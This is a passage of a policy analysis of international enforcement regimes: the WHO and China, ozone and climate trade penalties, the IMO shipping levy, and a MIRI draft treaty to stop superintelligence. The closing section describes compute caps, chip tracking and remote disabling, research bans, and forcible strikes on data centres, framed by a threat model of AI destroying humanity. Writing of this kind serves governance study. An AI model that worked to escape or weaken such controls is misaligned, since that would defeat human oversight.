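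The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split roughly evenly. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. He flew to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping on 28 January, and Xi agreed to a visit by international experts. On 30 January Tedros declared an emergency and said that China was setting a new standard for outbreak response.

At its members' request, the WHO commissioned an independent review from a panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia. The panel concluded in May 2021 that Tedros could have declared the emergency about a week earlier. It criticised the early response in China, but found that most governments had waited through February to see what would happen. It wanted the WHO to have the right to visit outbreak sites at short notice and to publish information without asking the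 government concerned. Another review committee, led by Lothar Wieler, then head of Germany's public health institute, thought that the Regulations were mostly sound but that governments had neglected them.

### Did China capture the WHO?

The American government has made the most prominent version of the charge. According to WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*, the US health department said in January 2026 that the WHO had praised China despite evidence of suppressed information, and had lost "critical weeks" by delaying its declaration of an emergency. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had earlier accused China of exerting undue influence over the WHO. The WHO rejects these accusations.

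The facts about the praise are hardly in dispute. How much harm the delay did is less certain, because most governments did very little when the declaration came on 30 January. They would probably have largely ignored it on 23 January too.

The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that Jim O'Neill, a deputy health secretary, has also accused the WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan at the end of 2019. Taiwan's disease control agency did email the WHO on 31 December. The email included a useful clue, that doctors had isolated patients in Wuhan, but it relied on news reports and asked the WHO for information. The WHO already knew of the outbreak by then.

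China did not have a strong financial hold on the organisation, though it had other ways to gain influence. In his withdrawal order, quoted in Colorado Politics' *US officially leaves the World Health Organization* (2026), President Trump complained that China paid nearly 90 per cent less than the United States.

The WHO has also deferred to governments that could not have captured it. In 2014 it waited until August to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that in June officials worried a declaration would anger Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, or damage their economies. These are three of the world's poorest countries, but WHO staff depended on their governments for access to patients and data, as they later depended on China's.

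Later events are also evidence against lasting Chinese control of the WHO. In 2021 Tedros said publicly that Chinese officials had withheld data from a team studying the origin of the virus, and that it was too early to rule out a laboratory accident. In May 2022 he called China's strict lockdown policy unsustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. In January 2023 the WHO accused China of under-reporting deaths. China has more lasting influence over the WHO's treatment of Taiwan, which has not attended the organization's annual assembly since 2016. But most member governments accept Beijing's position on Taiwan, so China can keep Taiwan out without controlling the WHO's staff.

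The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the WHO flattered China because it had no power to compel China to cooperate. But this weakness does not excuse everything the WHO said. In 2003 its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had even less legal authority, yet she openly criticised China for hiding SARS and advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong. Soon afterwards China dismissed its health minister and began to report far more cases. By 2020 China was much more powerful, and it might have responded to public criticism by withholding the little information it was giving the WHO. Tedros could still have thanked China for its cooperation without praising its openness.

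The WHO's flattery of China also did some of the harm that capture would have done. Governments and newspapers treated the WHO's announcements as its independent judgement, but some only repeated what China had told it. With a right to visit Wuhan, the WHO would have had less need to please Beijing. Its members have since revised the Regulations and adopted a new treaty, but neither gives the WHO that right.

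### The reforms of 2024 and 2025

The WHO's annual assembly, in which each member state has one vote, amended the Regulations in June 2024. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for a disease that is spreading widely and overwhelming health systems. The amendments also oblige the WHO to help countries obtain medicines and vaccines. They took effect for most states on 19 September 2025.

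On 20 May 2025 the assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty about preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Governments promise in the agreement to make plans, support research and cooperate on supplies, but they qualify many of these promises with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "subject to available resources" (WHO, 2025).

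Article 22 of the treaty denies the WHO's staff, including the director-general, any authority to change national laws or policies. They cannot make countries ban or accept travellers, or "impose vaccination mandates or therapeutic or diagnostic measures or implement lockdowns". The member states will set up a mechanism to help each other carry out the treaty, but it must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations.

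The treaty also gives a dissenting government good protection against the majority. If members can't reach consensus on an amendment, three-quarters of those voting can adopt it, but it binds only the states that accept it. A state can give notice of withdrawal once the treaty has been in effect for it for two years, and can leave a year after giving notice. A dictatorship that won over most of the members could pass resolutions, but it could not use this treaty to impose a new duty on other states without their consent.

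### The objections about sovereignty

Several governments still considered the reforms a threat. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said the Agreement violated national sovereignty, and Slovakia demanded that the committee vote on the text instead of adopting it by consensus. Italy abstained for similar reasons and rejected the amended Regulations two months later. The United States also rejected them, and its health department claimed they would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions.

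The amended International Health Regulations still define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, and Article 3 recognises each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. Article 22 of the Pandemic Agreement expressly denies the WHO any power to order measures such as lockdowns and mask mandates. The conservative writer Johnson (2025) argues in *Newly Adopted WHO Pandemic Pact Is a Step Toward ‘Global Surveillance Superstate’* that the Agreement authorises these measures, but the text does not support that claim. Article 16 calls for governments to study what makes people follow "public health and social measures", but it does not empower the WHO to impose them.

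Some of the fears had a better basis in earlier drafts. In 2022 governments proposed deleting the word "non-binding" from the Regulations and having states commit to following the WHO's recommendations during an emergency. Negotiators dropped both ideas. They also removed passages about fighting misinformation, according to the campaign group ADF International's *WHO Adopts Pandemic Treaty Without Censorship Provisions* (2025), although the word remains in the preamble. Early critics probably helped bring about these changes, but many of them kept attacking the final text as though it were the draft.

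The process for amending the Regulations is a more serious concern. A treaty normally binds a state only once the state ratifies it, but amendments to the Regulations bind every state that does not reject them in time. For most states the deadline for rejecting the 2024 amendments was 19 July 2025, ten months after the WHO sent them out. A distracted or badly staffed government could miss such a deadline and acquire new duties that its parliament never discussed. This default rule would matter more if the duties came with penalties, but at present a government that regrets not objecting can ignore them with few consequences.

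### The missing annex

The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

The annex is meant to be an exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies need to make vaccines. In a pandemic, participating companies would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of this share and reserve the rest for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

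Richer and poorer countries disagree about how strictly to bind companies that use shared pathogens. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developed countries want fast access to pathogens, in some proposals even for anonymous users, and have resisted compulsory contracts. Developing countries want everyone who uses the system to register and sign an enforceable contract. They argue that otherwise they would give up their pathogens with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. Their concern is reasonable, since rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. But too many conditions might slow research in the first weeks of an outbreak, when sharing matters most.

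Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. In September they met again to discuss which laboratories and databases should take part, and what a state must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the talks as calm but slow, with no consensus. In November governments said they still intended to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

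Enforceable contracts would give the WHO more power than anything else in the Agreement. It could make companies keep their promises and decide which countries received scarce vaccines first. A government that controlled the WHO's staff could favor its allies and make its critics wait. But the WHO would control at most about a fifth of the supply from the companies that signed, and the factories would still be in countries that could stop exports. Both facts limit what a government could gain by capturing the WHO and how much the system could help poor countries in a crisis.

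### Who pays for the WHO now

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. When the country joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on condition that the United States first paid what it owed. Estimates of the unpaid dues run from 130 million to 280 million dollars. Outlook India's *US Completes Withdrawal From World Health Organization* reports that some officials therefore argue the exit is incomplete. The American government disputes this and has refused to pay, and the WHO has no way to collect the money.

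The United States had supplied about a fifth of the WHO's funding. 林 reports that the organisation cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, from 5.3 billion to 4.2 billion dollars, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. It lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. 林 also says that the United States helped remove the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate by threatening to withhold money. The United States has now left the WHO, so it has much less to threaten that organisation with.

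The loss makes the WHO more dependent on its remaining donors, above all European governments, the European Commission and the Gates Foundation. Most of its income comes from voluntary contributions, and donors usually decide how the money is spent. The Insider's *Pulling the plug* notes that the WHO also relies on members' mandatory fees, and that late payment forces it to delay hiring specialists. In 2022 the members agreed to raise the fees in stages until they cover half of the core budget, and in May 2025 they approved another 20 per cent increase. Higher fees should reduce donors' influence over the WHO's programmes, but they also mean that the WHO would lose more if a large member refused to pay.

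China now owes the largest fee of any remaining member, about a fifth of the total under the UN scale that the WHO uses. In May 2025 it promised the WHO an extra 500 million dollars over five years. Seventeen months later, 林 found no public record of any payment. Even if China pays in full, the pledge amounts to 100 million dollars a year, about 5 per cent of the WHO's reduced budget. That would not replace the American money or give China comparable financial influence.

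China is seeking influence over the staff as well. In October 2026 it nominated a health official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros, whose second and last term ends in August 2027. At least six others are running. The WHO's executive board will shortlist up to three candidates, and the assembly will elect one in May 2027. A former senior WHO official told Reuters that China might use Song's candidacy to win other senior posts (*China nominates health official Song Li as WHO head*, The Straits Times).

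Song Li's chances of becoming director-general are uncertain. The Indian Express' *China’s WHO chief nominee has a Covid past* reports that she ran for director of the WHO's Western Pacific region in 2023 and lost to the candidate from Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people. Chinese nationals once headed four UN organisations at the same time, but Global News' *China nominates health official Song Li to lead WHO* reports that they now head only one. One of the former heads, Margaret Chan, led the WHO from 2007 to 2017, so a Chinese director-general would not be new and would not prove capture.

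A director-general who took orders from Beijing could still do harm, because the director-general picks the experts on the emergency committee and makes the final decision on whether to declare an emergency. He or she could delay the declaration or accept a government's false figures without comment. Other governments would then have to rely on their own doctors, laboratories and intelligence services to find out about an outbreak. Some can do this well, but many poor countries depend on the WHO for the warning.

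## Trade penalties for ozone, climate and shipping

The WHO cannot punish a government, but its members can, because each controls what crosses its own border. Several environmental agreements rely on this power. Members refuse or tax trade with states that don't join or that break the rules, so the central body needs no police and little money, and anyone who captured it would gain little. But the penalty only hurts if the members imposing it have large markets, so the biggest economies have a great deal of influence over which rules are enforced.

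### How the ozone treaty used trade

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so a country that refused to cut back would still benefit from everyone else's cuts and could attract the factories that other countries were closing.

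Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), they first promised to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, then tightened the limits until rich countries had to stop almost completely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got ten extra years.

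*Article 4* of the Protocol, published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), sets out the trade rules. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and stop buying those from non-members, and to stop subsidising exports of equipment that would help non-members make CFCs. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but dropped the idea because customs officers could not have identified such goods.

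A non-member can escape all the bans if it reports its data and the members find that it is fully complying. The penalty is therefore for making CFCs, and a government that merely dislikes treaties can avoid it. The bans can also apply to members. When the members add a new chemical, the change binds only the states that ratify it, but a state that has not accepted the limits on that chemical is treated as a non-member when it trades in it.

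For chemicals already on the list, the members can tighten the limits by a vote that binds all members six months later, including those who voted against it. Few international bodies have this power. In practice the members have decided by consensus. Since 1990 a vote has also needed majorities among both the developed and the developing countries, so neither group could use a vote to close down the other's industries.

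Members that miss their targets get gentler treatment than outsiders. Another member, the secretariat or the failing state itself can report the problem, and a committee of ten governments negotiates a plan to fix it. The full meeting of members can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop making CFCs in time. The other members restricted its exports but kept it eligible for aid, and donors paid to close its factories, which shut by the end of 2000. A later addition, UNEP's *Article 4A*, requires a member in this position to stop exporting even used and recycled chemicals, unless they are being sent for destruction. Smugglers had been passing off new CFCs as recycled ones.

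The Protocol's Multilateral Fund has spent several billion dollars since 1991 on the extra cost of switching factories in poorer countries to other chemicals. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it, and a decision needs a majority of each. China and India stayed out of the treaty until rich countries agreed to create the fund.

### How much did the trade rules contribute?

The treaty had 163 members by 1997, and today every state belongs. Most use of CFCs has ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Several other changes came with the trade rules and pushed in the same direction, so the rules may have been less effective than they look from this record.

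The rules were meant to get as many countries as possible to join and to keep CFC production from moving to those that did not. According to the policy analyst Duncan Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined because of the rules. It had planned to expand its CFC production, but its economy depended on exports and it joined in 1992. China and India, which joined at about the same time, had bargained mainly over money. The import bans began in 1990, the year governments agreed on the fund, so the dates of joining do not show how much of the effect came from the threat and how much from the aid.

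Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper than industry had predicted. American companies said in 1987 that no affordable alternatives existed, although DuPont, the largest American CFC producer, had announced in October 1986 that it could bring some to market within five years with the right incentives. And the United States had a strong reason to act, because its environment agency estimated that the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancer, would far exceed the costs even if no other country cut CFCs.

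The trade rules were probably most useful against the second danger, since a factory owner had little reason to move to a country that could not sell to the main markets. They also cost members almost nothing, because few countries stayed outside the treaty. It is much less certain that they would have worked on a large country for which stopping was expensive, and this was never tested under the ozone treaty.

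The Protocol's monitoring has since had one serious test. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities raided illegal producers, and emissions fell again without any trade penalty. Scientists in other countries could detect the cheating from air samples without needing permission to inspect factories.

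### Nordhaus's climate club

Greenhouse gases also mix through the whole atmosphere, but cutting them costs far more. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it does better by letting others act, which economists call free-riding. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using a tariff to change this incentive. Club members would all charge at least an agreed price for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted at home, and would put the same small percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

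Nordhaus chose a uniform tariff over a charge on the carbon in each product. Much of a country's carbon comes from domestic electricity, driving and heating rather than from making exports, so a carbon charge on its exports would often be too small to change its government's mind. A uniform tariff is also simpler, because customs officers only need to know where the goods come from.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to join, and a carbon price of 50 dollars a tonne would lead it to cut emissions by 40 million tonnes a year. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing and the most expensive cost 50 dollars a tonne, so the average is 25 dollars and the total is 1 billion dollars. Carbon tax payments are not part of this cost, because the country's own government keeps them. If each tonne does 50 dollars of damage worldwide and the country suffers 3 per cent of it, the country gains only 1.50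 dollars per tonne, or 60 million dollars, from its own cuts. Joining would leave it 940 million dollars worse off, so without a tariff it stays out.

If the country sells 100 billion dollars of goods a year to club members, their 3 per cent tariff comes to 3 billion dollars. If its exporters have to absorb half of that to keep their customers, staying out costs the country 1.5 billion dollars a year, and joining becomes cheaper.

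| | Carbon price of 50 dollars | Carbon price of 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions cut each year | 40 million tonnes | 80 million tonnes |
| Cost of the cuts | 1 billion dollars | 4 billion dollars |
| Benefit to the country itself | 0.06 billion dollars | 0.12 billion dollars |
| Net cost of joining | 0.94 billion dollars | 3.88 billion dollars |
| Tariff above which joining pays | 1.9 per cent | 7.8 per cent |

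Doubling the carbon price doubles both emissions cuts and their average cost. The total cost therefore quadruples, and the climate club needs a tariff about four times as high.

Nordhaus found the same pattern in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. He tried carbon prices from 12.50 to 100 dollars a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, only agreements that required almost no emissions cuts were stable. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought nearly every region into the club. At 50 dollars the club needed higher tariffs, and at 100 dollars even a 10 per cent tariff left many regions outside. Many economists now think a tonne of carbon dioxide does more than 100 dollars of damage, so a club might be easiest to hold together at prices too low to cover that damage.

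Retaliation is a bigger difficulty. If the outsider put its own 3 per cent tariff on 100 billion dollars of imports from the club, and foreign exporters had to absorb half, it would recover the entire 1.5 billion. The United States or China could do this, but a small country usually can't, because foreign companies would rather lose its business than cut their prices. Nordhaus's scheme would change international trade law to permit the club's tariff and forbid retaliation, but the countries most able to retaliate would have to agree to that change.

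The club also needs large founding members. If the country in the example sold only $10 billion of goods to the club, the tariff would cost it $150 million and it would stay out. A new club therefore needs at least two of the three largest markets, which are the United States, the European Union and China. Those founders could set a carbon price to suit themselves. Poorer countries object that they would face a tariff over a problem that richer countries largely caused. Members could exempt these countries or share the revenue with them, much as the ozone treaty gives poorer countries a grace period and a fund, but every exemption gives some country a reason to stay out.

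### The EU's border charge

The European Union has introduced a narrower measure for imports. Its factories and power stations must already hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Since 1 January 2026, companies that import iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity have also owed a charge for the emissions from making them. Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year are mostly exempt. They make up about nine in ten of the companies but account for very little of the emissions.

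No importer has paid yet. Companies will buy certificates for their 2026 imports from February 2027, at the average price of EU allowances, and must hand them in by the end of September 2027. The first bills will be low because the EU still gives its own heavy industry most of the allowances it needs for free, and reduces the charge on importers to match. The free allowances and the matching reduction shrink each year and end in 2034. Making a tonne of steel in a coal-fired furnace causes roughly two tonnes of emissions, so at an allowance price of 75 euros the full charge would be about 150 euros.

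Importers can deduct any carbon price that the producer has paid at home. A foreign government can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to Europe by charging its own carbon price. Turkey, India and Brazil have been setting up carbon markets, though each had other reasons as well.

India and China complain that the EU is making climate policy for countries that have no vote in it, and Russia brought a case at the World Trade Organization in 2025. The EU replies that it charges foreign producers what it charges its own, and that nobody has to sell steel to Europe. Both points are fair, but an exporter that has spent years building up European customers has less choice than the second suggests. The EU also does not treat all exporters alike. In an August 2025 joint statement on trade with the United States, it promised to work on more flexibility for American companies, although India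 had been asking for similar treatment for longer.

None of this is capture, because no international body is involved. Any government with a large enough market, including a dictatorship, can set a rule for other countries on its own. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in 2020, China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and stopped buying most Australian coal. Australia found other buyers for much of the barley and coal and did not withdraw its call, and China had lifted the duties by 2024. Even a huge market can't easily force a country that has other customers, but a club of all the large markets could.

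### A charge on ships

Shipping causes about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, much of it on the high seas, where no country is responsible. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for ships, agreed on a draft Net-Zero Framework that would have covered ocean-going ships larger than 5,000 gross tonnes.

*Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes two targets that each ship would have had for the greenhouse gas released per unit of energy in its fuel. The easier target would have been 4 per cent below ordinary fuel in 2028 and 30 per cent below by 2035. The harder one would have been 17 per cent below in 2028 and 43 per cent below by 2035. A ship would have paid 380 dollars for each tonne of emissions above the easier target's limit, and 100 dollars for each tonne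 between the two limits.

A ship on ordinary fuel in 2028 would therefore have paid the high rate on 4 per cent of its emissions and the low rate on another 13 per cent. That averages about 28 dollars per tonne emitted, so a large vessel emitting 100,000 tonnes a year would have owed about 2.8 million dollars. If the rates had stayed the same, the average would have reached 127 dollars per tonne by 2035. Researchers at University College London expected the charges to raise 11 to 12 billion dollars a year at first, for a fund to reward clean ships and help poorer countries.

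The IMO would have run the fund and kept a register of every ship's results, but governments would have enforced the rules. The country where a ship is registered must make sure it complies, and any country it visits can inspect it in port. Port inspections matter more, because owners can register a ship almost anywhere but have to unload where their customers are. Under the same pollution treaty, ports must not treat ships from non-member countries more favourably than other ships.

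Gabbatiss reports that 63 countries voted for the draft in April, including China, India, Brazil and the EU members, while 16 oil producers and others voted against. The United States had walked out of the talks earlier that week. The IMO scheduled the final step, formal adoption, for October. It required a two-thirds majority of the treaty members voting.

### How the United States stopped it

In August 2025 four American government departments jointly condemned the plan as a carbon tax on Americans "levied by an unaccountable UN organization", as Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Administration Slams UN Climate Framework as a Carbon Tax* (2025) reported. In October the government said it was considering restricted port access, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions against countries that supported the plan, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed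 for One Year*.

The threats made in private were more personal, according to nine diplomats interviewed for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek. An Asian ambassador was reportedly told that his country's sailors would be barred from going ashore in American ports, and a Jamaican negotiator that he would never be able to visit the United States again. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said publicly that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries. The American government denied making personal threats or intimidating anyone. Outsiders cannot check each story because the diplomats were anonymous, but the government had published its threats against states, and officials acknowledged that they had derailed the deal.

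On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49. Lloyd's List reported that 21 countries abstained and eight did not attend. If four countries had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied at 53 each and the motion would have failed, but adoption would still have required two-thirds of the votes. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) noted that some countries had changed position since April. Comparing the two tallies would not show how many, because at least 127 states took part in the October vote and only 108 had the right to vote on adoption itself.

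American threats do not explain all 57 votes for the delay. Oil exporters had their own reasons, and China, which had supported the draft in April, is unlikely to have voted for the delay out of fear for its diplomats' visas. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) suggests that some supporters preferred a delay because they expected to lose the main vote. Still, the threats to small countries probably decided the result because the vote was so close. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told AFP in an interview carried by SpaceDaily that he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years.

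The United States has no veto at the IMO and had not captured the organization, but its threat to withhold access to its ports and territory had the effect of a veto, and the government did not have to carry it out. Nordhaus's club also relies on restricting access, as would a plan to deny AI chips to states outside an AI treaty. Whoever controls the largest markets can therefore use such restrictions either to enforce a rule or to punish states for supporting one. The ozone treaty, by contrast, had US support from the start.

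Governments could still have blocked the rule after its adoption. A new rule lapses if a third of the treaty's members, or members with half of the world's shipping tonnage, object within ten months. Ship owners register more than 40 per cent of that tonnage in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands because registration there is cheap and convenient. A government that wanted to stop a rule could therefore get most of the tonnage it needed by putting pressure on three small countries.

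### What has happened since

Governments reopened the talks in spring 2026. By September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states still favoured a central system of charges and rewards, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*. The United States and Saudi Arabia remained opposed. In November, several delegations argued that the pollution treaty does not allow compulsory payments, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported.

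The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for the postponed vote but did not hold it. According to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, Dominguez said that forcing a decision could make later work on guidelines and verification harder. His concern is reasonable, since the same governments would have to inspect the ships. But waiting for agreement also rewards the states that made the threats, and other states learn that threats work.

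The members agreed on the outline of a weaker plan instead of voting. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the plan replaces the two targets with a single one that would later split in two, and leaves all the numbers undecided. Ship owners who missed the target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might profit from the investment. The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Governments will discuss the text in April 2027 and could adopt it that October.

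The Pacific island states, which had wanted a charge on every tonne, are now considering going to court. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, named the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea as options, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. A favourable opinion might help the islands in the negotiations. But if they somehow won a binding judgment against the United States at the International Court of Justice, they could only turn to the Security Council to enforce it, as Nicaragua did in 1986.

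## A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence

Restricting trade is also central to one of the most detailed plans for international limits on AI, a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published it in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI, tracks the chips, forbids some research and, as a last resort, lets members destroy data centres by force.

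The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such an AI, so the treaty limits things that inspectors can measure.

### Limits on training and chips

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is a rough guide to the model's abilities. The treaty would ban any new training run of more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. For runs in between, a developer would have to report its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would set a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models, because the public can download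 many of them and nobody can recall the copies.

The ban would start at training runs well below the size of some that companies had already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations. The treaty would allow people to keep using all of these models but prohibit training successors to them.

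The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. The owner could keep the chips and use them remotely. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in less than three hours, so inspectors would go to the largest sites first.

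Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest clusters to take two years. Many governments would therefore be in breach by the fifth month without having hidden anything, and the coalition could choose which of them to accuse.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Members would normally sell AI chips only to each other, and the coalition would track each chip from the factory to its data centre. MIRI expects the chips in countries outside the treaty to wear out or become obsolete. In member countries, the monitoring equipment might include a remote switch that lets the coalition's governing council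 disable chips when it cannot verify what they are doing.

### Why the treaty restricts research

Limits on computing become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use one estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a single H100 chip could do after three years what 16 can do now, and two years later an ordinary home computer might be enough. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong, so they propose stopping research into better training methods instead.

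Members would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that spreads training over many small sites, or that produces better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish this work. Research on AI for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

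These provisions would give a dictatorship a respectable reason to keep a register of scientists, restrict what they publish and question those who have gone abroad. A Chinese researcher who had fled to Europe might have to answer questions from officials of the government he fled. The researcher's home state may supervise the interviews, but that wouldn't protect him if he fears that state. Governments already misuse Interpol's notices in much the same way.

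### Inspections and Protective Actions

Any member that suspects a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

Article XII governs the use of force, which Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions. A member state may act if it has credible evidence that anybody, inside or outside the treaty, is breaking the rules to build superintelligence, or is about to. It may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate and must spare civilians where practical, and the state may not use it as a pretext to change a regime,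 take territory or gain resources. The state must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the other side has given up or destroyed its chips, or when the acting state itself decides that the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

The attacking state does not need prior permission, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The evidence requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because Article II counts any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A university that secretly repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run would meet that definition, even though the original model did not cause human extinction.

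Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better and written conditions make abuse harder. The argument is reasonable, since states attack suspected weapons programmes even without a treaty, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025. But they also cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent. A ban on using force to change a regime would have been very hard to apply there, because the targets included Saddam Hussein's security services.

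The treaty also probably could not make such attacks lawful. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and obligations under the Charter override those in other treaties. A state that never signed the AI treaty would keep its full protection under the Charter.

### Two governments in charge

The governing body, the Executive Council, would start with two members, the United States and China. They would set policy, pay the budget and appoint the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the system day to day. The director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once, but the council could recall them earlier. The council could admit other states, but Scher and colleagues prefer to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

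| Decision | Who takes it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the treaty | The council, by consensus | Either council member |
| Order a challenge inspection | The council, by consensus | Either council member, even if it is the suspect |
| Change a technical rule | The technical body | Either council member |
| Change a limit in an emergency | The director-general | Either council member after 30 days; unclear before then |
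| Approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors | Either country's inspectors |
| Take a Protective Action | Any member state | Nobody in advance |

The other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. An amendment would bind them as soon as the council agreed on it. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, lets each state decide whether to accept an amendment.

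The treaty grants some privileges to the United States and China by name, so both would keep them even if the council grew. Both countries' inspectors approve medium-sized training runs everywhere, and the technical body must pass all its information to both governments unfiltered. Scher and colleagues argue that neither country would join unless it could check the other for itself. They are probably right, but the information-sharing rule would also give both countries' intelligence services an overview of the world's AI industry.

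### If one council member became totalitarian

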